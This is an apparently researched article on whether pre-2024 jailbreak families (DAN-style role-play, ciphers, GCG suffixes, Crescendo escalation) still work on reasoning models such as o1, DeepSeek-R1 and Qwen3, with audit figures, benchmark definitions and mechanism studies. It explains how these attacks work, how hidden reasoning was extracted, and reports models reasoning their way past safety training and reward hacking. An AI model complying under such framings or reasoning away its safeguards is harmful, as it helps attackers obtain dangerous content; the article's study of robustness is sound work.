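# Do older jailbreak techniques still work on reasoning models? What public red-team audits found and why their numbers conflict

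## The four families of jailbreak and the models they were retried on

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to comply with a request its developer trained it to refuse. Users began sharing jailbreaks for ChatGPT within weeks of its release on November 30, 2022. By April 2024, users and researchers had published the four kinds that testers still retry: role-play templates, encodings and ciphers, optimized suffixes, and conversations that escalate over several turns. All four predate reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out a chain of thought before answering. Reasoning models began to arrive in September 2024, and companies and researchers then tried the older techniques on them in red-team audits, tests in which people or programs attack a model and report how often they succeed. The audits' results differ widely. Published success rates for DeepSeek-R1,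 for example, range from about 25% to 100%.

### Refusal training and why it fails

A chat model gets most of its abilities from pretraining on a very large body of text. Its developer then trains it to follow instructions and, using ratings from people or another model, to refuse certain requests. This safety training leaves the knowledge from pretraining in place and gives the model a tendency to refuse inputs that look like the ones used in that training. A jailbreak works by keeping that tendency from taking effect.

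*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two reasons why jailbreaks can work. The first is competing objectives. A model learns to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harm, and a prompt can make these goals conflict, so that refusing would mean disobeying an instruction that looks harmless on its own. The second is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more kinds of input than safety training does, so the model understands some kinds well but has never learned to refuse harmful requests in them.

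They tested both ideas on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, using 32 harmful requests taken from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red teaming. One attack, which included instructions ruling out the usual wording of a refusal, worked on 25% of the requests against GPT-4. When the researchers reversed those instructions and changed nothing else, it worked on none, as expected if competing objectives were the cause. The best evidence for mismatched generalization came from Base64, a standard way of writing data as plain characters. An attack using it succeeded on 34% of requests against GPT-4 but only 3% against the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, which mostly could not read the input.

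Every role-play attack failed against Claude v1.3, including one that worked on 75% of requests against GPT-4. Wei and colleagues found signs that Anthropic had trained Claude specifically against harmful role-play. Claude refused even a harmless request when it was presented as role-play. Yet for each of the 32 requests, at least one of the 28 attacks they tried succeeded. Training against role-play had not protected Claude from the other families of attack, which is a good reason to assess each family separately.

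The two reasons remain a hypothesis. Wei and colleagues could confirm them only indirectly because they had no access to the training of the closed models, and *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes the causes as insufficiently understood. But no other account has replaced theirs, and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) takes it as a starting point. Wei and colleagues also predicted that larger models would not fix the problem and could make it worse, because safety training would have to cover each new ability. Reasoning models are a hard test of that prediction, since they have more abilities to exploit and some of them also learn to reason about safety rules before they answer.

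### The four families

Role-play was the first of the four families. Its templates ask the model to speak as a character to whom the rules do not apply, and they exploit competing objectives, because a refusal would break character. *Breaking ChatGPT* (Getahun, 2023) traces the best-known template, DAN (for "Do Anything Now"), to the Reddit user walkerspider, an engineering student who posted it in December 2022 after about an hour and a half of testing. Others soon copied and revised it. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) covers 1,405 jailbreak prompts, of this and related kinds, that 803 user accounts shared online between December 2022 and December 2023. The five most effective succeeded 95% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of those five had stayed online for more than 240 days.

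OpenAI was already countering jailbreak prompts by late 2023. About 71% of the prompts that Shen and colleagues tested succeeded less than 10% of the time against the ChatGPT version of November 6, 2023. That version predates the first reasoning model by ten months, so if DAN fails against a later OpenAI model, patching may explain the failure just as well as reasoning does.

Encodings and ciphers exploit mismatched generalization, because the model can read the disguised request but its safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary language. The computer scientist Boaz Barak reported a Morse-code jailbreak of GPT-4 on Twitter in early 2023, and Wei and colleagues published their Base64 results in July. In August, *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe* (Yuan, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) presented CipherChat, a systematic test of the idea in English and Chinese. On average across 11 kinds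 of unsafe request, the best English encoding got past GPT-4's safety training 72.1% of the time and GPT-3.5 Turbo's 23.7%, the same pattern that Base64 had shown. But a variant with no encoding drew unsafe answers from GPT-4 to 70.9% of English requests about crime, about as many as the real ciphers did. The role-play framing around a cipher may therefore account for a good part of these results, and for some of the success of "cipher attacks" in audits.

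In the optimized-suffix family, a program writes the suffix. The first strong version was Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues published in July 2023 in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. GCG searches for a string of characters, often meaningless to a human reader, that makes a model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing. This exploits the model's tendency to continue as it has begun, which is another case of competing objectives. The search needs the model's internal weights, so against a closed model an attacker has to rely on transfer, developing the suffix on an open model and hoping it works on the closed one.

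GCG produced 99 of 100 harmful behaviors on the open model Vicuna. Suffixes transferred to other models succeeded up to 84% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and up to 66% on Google's PaLM-2, but only 2.1% on Claude. Zou and colleagues suggest that the GPT models were more vulnerable because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's outputs and so resembled them. If so, transfer rates depend on how closely two models are related, and a suffix from 2023 is a poor test of an unrelated model.

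Multi-turn escalation spreads the request over a conversation. Several such attacks appeared in the first half of 2024, and audits most often name Crescendo, from Microsoft. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) describes a dialogue that starts innocently and moves toward the forbidden content in small steps, each building on the model's previous reply. Crescendo exploits the weight a model gives to recent text, especially text it wrote itself. It probably also benefits from mismatched generalization, since no single message looks like the blunt requests that safety training covers.

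Crescendo succeeded in 69 of 70 system-task pairs when run by hand on seven chat systems and ten tasks, with up to four attempts at each task, although in two of those pairs the output triggered a filter outside the model. Some of the tasks were mild (one was a profane rant about inflation), so the near-perfect score does not carry over to the most dangerous requests. The automated version did 29 to 61% better than rival methods against GPT-4 on a common set of requests. Russinovich and colleagues also noted that benchmarks at the time tested only single messages.

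### The reasoning models

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* introduced o1 on September 12, 2024, and OpenAI released an early version, o1-preview, the same day. OpenAI had trained o1 to reason at length before replying, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Other developers released similar models within months.

| Model | Public release | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
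| o1-preview (OpenAI) | September 12, 2024 | hidden; the user sees a summary |
| o1 (OpenAI) | December 5, 2024 | hidden; the user sees a summary |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | shown |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 24, 2025 | shown when extended thinking is on |
| o3 (OpenAI) | April 16, 2025 | hidden; the user sees a summary |

The date for the full o1 comes from TechTarget's *OpenAI o3 and o4 explained*. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (2025) called its model the first hybrid reasoning model on the market, meaning that it could either answer at once or think step by step first. Anthropic calls the second setting extended thinking and explained that it gives the same model more time. An audit of "Claude 3.7 Sonnet" therefore has to state whether extended thinking was on.

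Reasoning models are close in structure to the chat models before them. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) note in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* that developers build them on top of finished chat models; R1, for instance, is built on DeepSeek-V3. It is therefore reasonable to expect some of the old weaknesses to survive. The survey, which covers work up to June 2025, found that reasoning had not made models uniformly safer, and that some reasoning models were as vulnerable as their predecessors or more so.

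Whether testers can see a model's reasoning affects an audit. With R1, they can read the chain of thought, find what led it toward a refusal, and revise the attack. The reasoning may also contain harmful details even when the final answer is a refusal. OpenAI said it hid o1's chain of thought for several reasons, including competitive advantage. It also wanted to keep the raw reasoning free of safety training so that it could monitor it, and did not want users to see that unaligned reasoning.

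As of December 2026, all five models have been superseded. OpenAI has retired o1-preview and deprecated o1, and OpenAI (2025) now lists o3 as removed from ChatGPT and deprecated for developers. Early audits of these OpenAI models are therefore hard or impossible to repeat, but anyone can still download R1's weights and test them. The leading public models are now Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra series and Google's Gemini 4.

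### How audits count, and what they ask

Nearly every audit reports an attack success rate, or ASR. In its plain form:

ASR = (harmful requests for which the attack worked) ÷ (harmful requests tested)

If an attack works on 18 of 50 requests, its attack success rate (ASR) is 36%. That figure depends on what counts as success and how many tries each request gets. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) defines the rate over individual test prompts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) describes a common version that counts a request as broken if any permitted attempt succeeds. Suppose a tester sends ten jailbreak prompts for each of 50 requests, and exactly one of the ten works for each request. The same transcripts then give an ASR of 10% under the first definition and 100% under the second.

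Auditors rarely write all of their harmful requests themselves. Many early papers used AdvBench, the list of 520 requests that accompanied GCG. A language model generated the requests, and they are repetitive; 24 of them ask for bomb-making instructions. Three public sets from 2024 were designed to improve on it, and they appear throughout the audits of reasoning models.

HarmBench is the largest set, with 510 harmful behaviors. Mazeika and colleagues, from several universities, Microsoft and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, had surveyed earlier work and found at least nine ways of evaluating attacks, whose results couldn't be compared across papers. Of the 510 behaviors, 400 are text: 200 standard requests, 100 that come with a passage of context, and 100 that ask for copyrighted material. Two audits can both cite HarmBench and still test rather different requests. Reciting copyrighted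 text is quite a different failure from helping with a weapon, but each counts as one success for the attacker. Requests with realistic context also raise success rates substantially, according to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026).

JailbreakBench, by Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), is smaller, with 100 harmful behaviors in ten categories drawn from OpenAI's usage policies. It pairs each behavior with a harmless request on the same topic, so testers can catch a model that scores well by refusing everything. Only 55 of the 100 behaviors are original; 27 come from HarmBench and a related competition, and 18 from AdvBench. The benchmark also keeps a public archive of jailbreak prompts that have worked, which makes it easy for testers to replay old attacks on new models and for developers to train against them.

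Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) introduced the third set, StrongREJECT, in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. They argued that researchers often exaggerate how well their jailbreaks work, partly because they count any reply that is not a refusal as a success. The set has 313 requests in six categories, all with answers that a person could check. The scorer gives a refusal zero and otherwise averages how specific and how convincing the reply is, on a scale from 0 to 1. An average StrongREJECT score therefore measures how useful the replies are to an attacker, and is not directly comparable with an ASR.

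### Who publishes the audits

Security and compliance companies publish audits fastest. Holistic AI's *Red Teaming & Jailbreaking Audit Library* includes an audit of Claude 3.7 Sonnet dated February 28, 2025, four days after the model's release. The audit gives a one-line score for 37 jailbreak attempts. University groups and nonprofits take longer and usually publish more of their method. Government bodies, mainly the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also test models, sometimes before release and with access that outsiders lack.

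The labs also test their own models. In its o1 announcement, OpenAI reported that o1-preview scored 0.84 on a StrongREJECT jailbreak test, compared with 0.22 for GPT-4o. On that version of the scale, higher means safer. OpenAI (2025) published a system card, which describes a model's abilities and safety tests, on the day it released o3.

Most of these publishers benefit from reporting either a high or a low success rate. Several vendors sell the protection their audits recommend. Cisco and Enkrypt AI, for example, both published alarming results for R1 in early 2025, and both sell filters and monitoring to companies that deploy such models. A lab would rather report a low success rate for attacks on its own product, while academics presenting a new attack want a high one, as Souly and colleagues complained. These incentives don't make a figure wrong, but they are a reason to look for the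 request list, the number of attempts and the judging method before the headline percentage. The shortest vendor audits tend to leave out at least one of these details.

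## How a reasoning model decides to refuse

A chat model with no chain of thought starts answering immediately, and its first few words largely determine whether it refuses or complies. A reasoning model's answer also depends on the chain of thought before it, which could offset both weaknesses that Wei and colleagues described in 2023. If the chain of thought restates a disguised request in plain language, the model then has the kind of input that its safety training covered. If the chain of thought includes a safety rule, that rule can outweigh an instruction to stay in character or to avoid the usual words of a refusal.

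OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) includes a sample of o1 refusing a jailbreak attempt. The user encoded a request for payment methods that would keep the police from tracing a pornographic website, and surrounded the request with instructions that encouraged the model to comply. In its chain of thought, o1 decodes the message, restates it, identifies the wish to avoid the police as the problem, and goes through the relevant policy. It writes that the user "is effectively tricking me," then refuses in one sentence. OpenAI selected this sample, so it illustrates the process but doesn't show how often it works.

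Reasoning can also lead a model toward complying. The model builds on its earlier reasoning steps, so if it starts by working out how to fulfil a request, it tends to continue in that direction. Its ability to decode a cipher also helps the attacker if it doesn't then refuse the decoded request. Some models have proved less safe with reasoning on than off. The effect depends largely on what the developer trained the model to do with its reasoning.

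### What o1 and R1 learned about safety

OpenAI trained its o-series models with a method it calls deliberative alignment, which teaches a model the text of the company's safety rules and how to reason from them. Earlier methods used such rules only to produce labels or ratings, and the model had to infer the rules from those. OpenAI argued that this was an inefficient way to learn where the boundaries lie, and that answering instantly left no time for borderline cases. The training has four steps:

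1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data.
2. It gives a reasoning model safety-related prompts together with the rules for that type of request, and collects responses whose chains of thought refer to the rules. A scoring model that has access to the rules filters these responses.
3. It removes the rules from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on what is left, so that the model learns to recall the rules without seeing them.
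4. It applies reinforcement learning, with the same scoring model supplying the reward.

None of this requires people to write or label answers. But step 3 puts safety policy into the chain of thought, which is in tension with OpenAI's statement three months earlier that it wanted o1's raw reasoning free of safety training.

According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek instead developed the model's reasoning mainly on mathematics, coding and logic problems, where a program can check the answer. Safety became an explicit reward only in a second stage of reinforcement learning. For this, DeepSeek trained a safety scorer on 106,000 prompts with responses labeled safe or unsafe under its guidelines. This scorer assessed the whole response, including the chain of thought, whereas the helpfulness scorer looked only at the final answer. DeepSeek used both scorers only in the last 400 of the stage's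 1,700 steps because it had found that longer use could lead to reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn a high score without getting better at the task.

R1 therefore learned from its safety reward whether a response was acceptable, while o1 also learned the text of the rules behind such judgments. In this respect, R1's safety training looks more like an ordinary chat model's than like o1's. An auditor can't tell from the label "reasoning model" whether the developer trained the chain of thought to check requests against rules, and a jailbreak result for one of these two models is weak evidence about the other.

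Some later work supports the idea that it matters whether a model has rules to reason about. *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) found that reasoning models generally followed written specifications better than models tuned only to follow instructions. It also tested a method that introduces safety rules near the end of the reasoning and then checks the draft against every rule. This reduced violations with little overhead. However, models trained with deliberative alignment can still behave unsafely, which *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes to the base model.

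### OpenAI's results for o1

In September 2024, OpenAI reported that o1-preview scored far higher than GPT-4o on StrongREJECT jailbreaks. In December it compared the full o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and wrote that o1 "dramatically outperforms" GPT-4o across its safety tests. It plotted resistance to StrongREJECT jailbreaks against performance on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that a cautious model may wrongly refuse. o1 improved on the earlier models on both, so its jailbreak score did not come from refusing everything.

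The December comparison used a strict measure called goodness@0.1. For each harmful request, the tester applies every jailbreak in the set and averages the safety scores of the worst 10% of responses. This approximates an attacker who already knows which jailbreaks work best on each request and uses one of them. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model resists the jailbreaks in the set. But this is a fixed prompt set, written in advance and sent to every model, and nobody revises a prompt after it fails. o1 also differs from GPT-4o in much more than its chain of thought, so the gap between their scores reflects all of OpenAI's changes together.

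By April 2025, OpenAI's models scored so close to the maximum on these tests that the tests could barely distinguish one model from the next. OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card* reports the share of each model's outputs that were not unsafe. On jailbreaks collected from human red-teamers, o3 scored 1.00, o4-mini 0.99 and o1 0.97. On StrongREJECT, o3 scored 0.97 and o4-mini 0.96, and OpenAI judged both models roughly equal to o1. Later that year, o3 also proved robust in Anthropic's safety tests, which OpenAI took as a sign of the value of reasoning. But comparing o3 with other models can't separate the effect of reasoning from the effects of the rest of o3's training.

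### Giving the same model more time

A cleaner test keeps the model fixed and changes only how much it reasons. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues ran this kind of test at OpenAI on o1-preview and o1-mini in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025). They varied inference-time compute, the computation a model uses while answering, by requesting more or less reasoning effort. They did not train the models against the attacks in the study or tell them what kind of attack to expect.

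Many of the tasks were artificial, so that nobody could dispute whether an attack had worked. In one, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked block of text, which the attacker used to try to make it answer 42. Several attacks faded on tasks like this as reasoning grew:

- Many-shot attacks fill a prompt with examples of a model giving in. For any fixed length of attack, the success rate fell toward zero, although it sometimes rose at first because the model needed some reasoning to follow the attacker's pattern.
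- An automated attacker that revised its prompt after each failure, for up to 25 attempts, also did worse.
- Instructions planted in a web page stopped working altogether in most settings.
- Attacks that used the model's internals to optimize part of its input usually lost ground, but they still worked well when the attacker controlled enough of the input.

In StrongREJECT, the test most relevant to older jailbreaks, Zaremba and colleagues applied 35 jailbreaks from social media and research papers to 60 harmful requests. The goodness@0.1 score rose almost steadily as reasoning increased. This is the best evidence that reasoning itself weakens known jailbreaks, because the model's training was the same throughout. But OpenAI had already taught these models to reason about safety, so the result doesn't show what more reasoning would do for a model without that training.

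Human attackers also found o1-preview harder to jailbreak when it reasoned longer. Forty red-teamers attacked it at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. The average number of attempts per success about doubled, from 11.0 at the lowest level to 22.6 at the highest, with little difference among the three middle levels. The testers still collected 20 working prompts at every level. When reused at the other levels, these prompts succeeded 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest, but the top three levels were almost the same.

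Extra reasoning gave no clear protection when the automated attacker could freely rewrite StrongREJECT's harmful requests. The attacker succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues blame the scoring. They argue that the attacker often removed the harmful intent, and the model then properly answered a harmless question still related to the original. They saw something similar when they reworded requests as questions about the past, which raised the success rate of many-shot attacks from under 5% to as much as 25%. One reply that counted as a failure by the model described in general terms how people had plagiarized academic work.

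This explanation is plausible, but the exception is no less important. A jailbreak often works by making a forbidden request look permitted. If the rules don't clearly cover the disguised version, a model can reason about them at length and still find no reason to refuse. Zaremba and colleagues acknowledge this in their list of requirements for a safe response: the model must tell instructions from data, suitable rules must exist, the model must know them, and it must apply them to unfamiliar cases. Their experiments address only how well the model applies the rules to unfamiliar cases.

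Longer reasoning also did not guarantee that a given response would resist attack. At every level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of responses with the most reasoning than in those of median length. The researchers think the model had become stuck in unproductive loops. Attackers have since learned to target the chain of thought itself, but these attacks are new to reasoning models, so they don't show whether older jailbreaks still work.

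### When an attacker can read the reasoning

OpenAI's experiments used large models whose reasoning users cannot see. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) ran similar tests on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, including distilled R1 models, which are smaller models that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1. They set the length of the reasoning directly, from 100 to 16,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), by cutting it off at the limit and prompting the model to continue when it stopped early.

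Longer reasoning also helped these smaller models on some tasks. QwQ-32B, a model from Alibaba's Qwen team, ignored instructions planted in its input about 75% of the time with the longest reasoning, up from 35% with the shortest. It protected a secret in its prompt about 80% of the time, up from about 60%. But longer reasoning did not clearly improve how often models refused plain harmful requests. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70% of them whatever the reasoning limit. In the first two tasks, the prompt told the model what to ignore or protect, and longer reasoning gave it more opportunity to apply that instruction. Wu and colleagues suggest that harmful requests are too ambiguous for extra reasoning to help. A model that has never learned clear safety rules would also have little to apply to them.

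Those figures concern the final answer. When the researchers examined the reasoning instead, the trend reversed. On planted instructions, the robustness of a distilled R1 model with 14 billion parameters fell from about 90% to below 20% as its reasoning grew longer. On harmful requests the reasoning models lost 20 to 40%. Wu and colleagues explain the reversal with a simple bound. If every token carries at least a probability *p* of being unsafe, given the text before it, then for a chain of *L* tokens:

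P(at least one unsafe token) ≥ 1 − (1 − *p*)^*L*

With *p* at one in 10,000, the bound is about 1% for a chain of 100 tokens and about 80% for a chain of 16,000. The bound holds only if the risk never drops to zero, and the risk may be close to zero once a model has settled on refusing. This may be why the decline on harmful requests was milder than the formula predicts.

Harmful content in the chain of thought matters more when an attacker wants dangerous instructions, because they can copy them from the reasoning. It matters less when an attacker plants instructions in a document, since they usually want to change the model's final output. An audit that counts harmful reasoning can make R1 look worse than o1 only because R1's reasoning is visible. Hiding the reasoning only partly solves the problem. Wu and colleagues cite a public contest in which participants extracted hidden reasoning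 from o1-preview and o1-mini at least ten times each, in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

### Where extra reasoning pays off

*Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, October 2025) proposes an explanation for why more reasoning defeats some attacks and barely affects others. It starts from one of OpenAI's less encouraging results, a test of a version of o1 on images altered to make vision models misclassify them. The alterations succeeded 46% of the time, and still 39% at the highest level of reasoning shown.

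The Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis holds that extra inference compute helps more when the parts of an attack resemble the model's training data. A model has to interpret the input correctly before it can apply a rule, and an unfamiliar attack can prevent that. If this is right, reasoning would help most in models that are already fairly robust.

The main experiment compared three related models that accept images. They had no, light or heavy adversarial training, which means training on attacked examples. An attacker altered an image step by step until the model gave a chosen wrong answer. As a crude stand-in for more reasoning, the researchers repeated a defensive instruction up to five times. This hardly helped the model without adversarial training, raising the average number of steps the attack needed from 6.2 to 7.4. For the heavily trained model, the average rose from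 25.4 to 63.2. The lightly trained model benefited clearly only when the researchers limited the attacker to smaller changes. They also tested a model that produces long chains of thought, which helped it much only after the part that processes images had adversarial training.

McDonald and colleagues tested altered images, mostly on small models, and did not test text jailbreaks. If the hypothesis also holds for text, reasoning should help most against techniques that developers have trained against, and less against requests disguised in a new way. Old, widely shared templates such as DAN would then be among the first jailbreaks to become less effective.

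### The 2026 comparison of 32 models

Li, Zhen and colleagues at Huawei (2026) tested the role of reasoning on a much larger scale in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*. They compared 32 open models from 13 families, released between September 2023 and December 2025. They combined five sets of harmful requests with 56 jailbreak techniques and made 4.6 million model calls. A safety classifier from Alibaba's Qwen team assessed each response nine times, and the majority verdict determined whether the attack counted as successful.

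OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B ranked safest, and Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking and GPT-OSS-120B were also in the top three. All three are reasoning models, and Li and colleagues attribute their ranking to reasoning and self-reflection, which can help a model abandon an unsafe line of thought. The ranking only modestly supports that claim. The most vulnerable families were Seed-OSS, the distilled R1 models and Mistral v0.3, and the first two are also reasoning models. Gemma-3-27B-IT, which is not a reasoning model, finished in the top five. The ranking also uses each model's worst results, including those from attacks that imitate a chain of thought, so it does not directly measure resistance to older jailbreaks.

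Comparing one model with reasoning on and off is more informative. Across the two request sets that include jailbreaks, reasoning made both GPT-OSS models, Seed-OSS and GLM-4.5-Air safer, but several Qwen3 models and Huawei's own openPangu less safe. Li and colleagues give a breakdown for four models on one of those sets, SORRY-Bench, showing the share of requests that led to unsafe content.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on, answer only | Reasoning on, answer or chain of thought |
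|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8.8% | 11.5% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.0% | 13.3% | 21.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.5% | 9.3% | 15.4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 14.9% | 9.1% | 12.3% |
| Average | 9.3% | 10.8% | 16.3% |

Li and colleagues use the last column, which counts a response as unsafe if either the chain of thought or the final answer is unsafe. By that measure, reasoning tripled the attack success rate for Qwen3-32B, but the rate only roughly doubled when counting final answers alone. On average, most of the apparent harm from reasoning was in chains of thought that came before an acceptable answer. But the three Qwen3 models also gave more unsafe answers when they reasoned, which is the clearest sign in these studies that reasoning can lead a model to comply.

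Distillation on R1's reasoning usually weakened a model's safety. One attack's success rate against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on AdvBench rose from 7.9% to 58.6% after DeepSeek distilled R1's reasoning into the model. In most model families, the larger models were more vulnerable, much as Wei and colleagues had predicted in 2023. Role-play and GCG suffixes remained among the most effective of the 56 techniques, so reasoning had not made older jailbreaks obsolete against the open models of 2025.

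### How often a jailbreak works and how harmful the answer is

An attack success rate gives every success the same weight. Lu, Fan and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Really Reduce Harmfulness from Jailbreaking?* that reasoning makes a jailbreak less likely to work, but may make the answer more detailed and usable when the model does comply. They define a response's harm by multiplying how dangerous each topic is by how much detail the response gives on it, then adding up the results. Expected harm can therefore rise while the success rate falls.

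Lu and colleagues' mathematical argument depends heavily on its assumptions, including that further reasoning can turn an acceptable topic into a forbidden one but never the reverse. The Qwen3 results above suggest that the reverse does happen. Their experiments are more useful, and used AdvBench to compare three reasoning models with similar models that don't reason. Under three published attacks, o1-preview responded to 59.2%, 18.2% and 5.7% of the jailbreak prompts, compared with 69.4%, 26.4% and 12.2% for GPT-4o. R1's rates were only 1 to 8 percentage points lower than DeepSeek-V3's, and it still responded to more than 90% of the prompts under two of the attacks. The small gap is at least consistent with R1's lighter safety training.

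Judges compared pairs of replies and chose the one that was more harmful and more specific. Five human volunteers assessed 150 pairs. They chose o1-preview's reply over GPT-4o's in about 63% of comparisons, counting a draw as half a win, but chose the reply from QwQ, the third reasoning model, only slightly more often than its counterpart's. Three language models also acted as judges and mostly rated the reasoning models' replies as worse, although one rated QwQ's as less harmful. The evidence that reasoning models give more harmful replies is therefore fairly good for o1-preview and weak for the others. The comparisons don't measure how much worse a reply was, so they cannot establish whether total expected harm went up.

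An audit can rank two models differently depending on whether it counts every response or only the most harmful ones. Lu and colleagues tested an attack that drew responses from o1-preview less often than from GPT-4o (18.2% of the time versus 26.4%). But when they had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of each response from 1 to 5, 9.1% of o1-preview's responses received the top rating, compared with 3.7% of GPT-4o's.

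## Role-play templates

Role-play jailbreaks are the easiest to retry, because anyone can paste a template from 2023 into a new model. Testers tried this on most of the early reasoning models. In one series of audits, successes ranged from 0 to 36 out of 37 attempts, and the models' ability to reason explains little of that range.

### Why a persona gets past a refusal

A persona can work because it creates competing objectives, staying in character and refusing, but this explanation leaves open whether the model still identifies the request as harmful. A chain of thought that restates the request should help the model refuse if the story hid the harm, but may change little if the model identified the harm and complied anyway.

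Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, found evidence that models detect the harm in a request and comply anyway. They tested four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using requests from AdvBench and HarmBench. For each harmful request, they wrote a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form, then put both into four role-play "wrappers", each made of a persona, a scenario and instructions for the reply. Without a wrapper, the models refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of the harmful requests, depending on the model and the benchmark. With a wrapper, the average refusal rate across the four wrappers was at most 10.4%.

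To see what had changed inside the models, the researchers took the average internal state for harmful requests and subtracted the average for harmless ones. This gives a contrast, *r* for plain requests and *d* for wrapped ones. The part of the original contrast that survives the wrapper is:

score = (*d* · *r*) ÷ (*r* · *r*)

A score near 1 means that the model separates harmful from harmless requests about as strongly with the wrapper as without it, and a score near 0 means that little of that separation remains. In three of the models, on AdvBench requests where role-play had overturned a refusal, the score was 0.75 to 0.80 across the words of the request but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the point where the model's reply begins. For requests that the model still refused despite the wrapper, the score at that point was 0.26 to 0.30.

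These scores show only a correlation, so Chowdhury and colleagues also edited the models' internal states. Putting the missing contrast back at the start of the reply restored refusal in up to 100% of cases, with no change to the prompt. That test used the same requests to build the edit and to measure its effect, but related edits also worked on new requests in most settings. The Llama and Qwen models had a standard system message with the plain requests but not with the wrapped ones, which may account for part of the drop in refusals. But Gemma, whose format does not allow a system message, showed the same pattern.

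### What a reasoning step can change

Unlike a cipher, a role-play prompt usually leaves the request in plain view, so the model has to recognize the role-play itself as a way of getting a forbidden answer. o1 did something like this in OpenAI's published sample. But a model can also accept the role-play's premises and use its chain of thought to work out what the character would say and play the role well.

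Some reasoning models can reason their way into complying with harmful requests without a role-play prompt. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) found that several open models, including distilled R1 models, got around their own safety training in the chain of thought after further training on harmless subjects such as mathematics and code. The models could still recognize that the requests were harmful, but they rated the harm lower as they reasoned. Raising that rating again could restore refusals. A persona presumably makes this easier by giving the model a reason to comply.

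Chowdhury and colleagues directly compared one model, Qwen3-14B, with reasoning on and off. The table shows the share of requests that led to harmful compliance, with the role-play figures averaged over the four wrappers.

| Requests | Plain, reasoning off | Plain, reasoning on | Role-play, reasoning off | Role-play, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (257) | 0.0% | 0.4% | 97.4% | 91.1% |
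| HarmBench (200) | 25.0% | 29.5% | 87.5% | 87.9% |

Reasoning helped slightly on AdvBench and not at all on HarmBench. Qwen3-14B answered at least a quarter of the HarmBench requests without any jailbreak, so role-play added about 60 percentage points rather than 88.

The model had only 1,536 tokens for its reasoning and answer together, which is short for a reasoning model. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore conclude only that the weakness persists with reasoning turned on. They also cite earlier work on role-play in which models acknowledged the risk in their reasoning and complied anyway. These findings don't transfer easily to o1, which OpenAI trained to check requests against written rules. Li and colleagues also found that reasoning often made Qwen3 models' answers less safe.

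### Holistic AI's audits

Holistic AI, a London company that sells software for testing and governing AI systems, published audits of five models in February and March 2025. For its *DeepSeek R1 Red Teaming & Jailbreaking Audit*, the company sent R1 and o1 a fixed set of 37 jailbreaks, 100 harmful requests without a jailbreak, and 100 benign requests on matching topics. The audit attributes the 200 requests without a jailbreak to a "Cornell University dataset", but the footnote leads to JailbreakBench. A language model sorted each response as safe or unsafe, and human experts then checked the result.

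| Model | Reasoning during the test | Jailbreaks resisted | Unsafe responses to the 200 plain requests | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | yes | 37 of 37 | 5 | February 5, 2025 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | yes | 37 of 37 | 0 | February 28, 2025 |
| GPT-4.5 | no | 36 of 37 | 0 | March 14, 2025 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | yes | 12 of 37 | 2 | February 5, 2025 |
| Grok-3 | yes | 1 of 37 | not tested | February 25, 2025 |

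The figures for plain requests are each model's total unsafe responses minus its successful jailbreaks. Holistic AI turned on Claude's extended thinking, with a limit of 16,000 tokens, to make the comparison with o1 and R1 fair. It ran xAI's Grok-3 in "Think" mode. Holistic AI's *Grok-3 Red Teaming & Jailbreaking Audit* (2025) calls that test preliminary because xAI did not yet offer programmatic access, so Holistic AI could run only the 37 jailbreaks.

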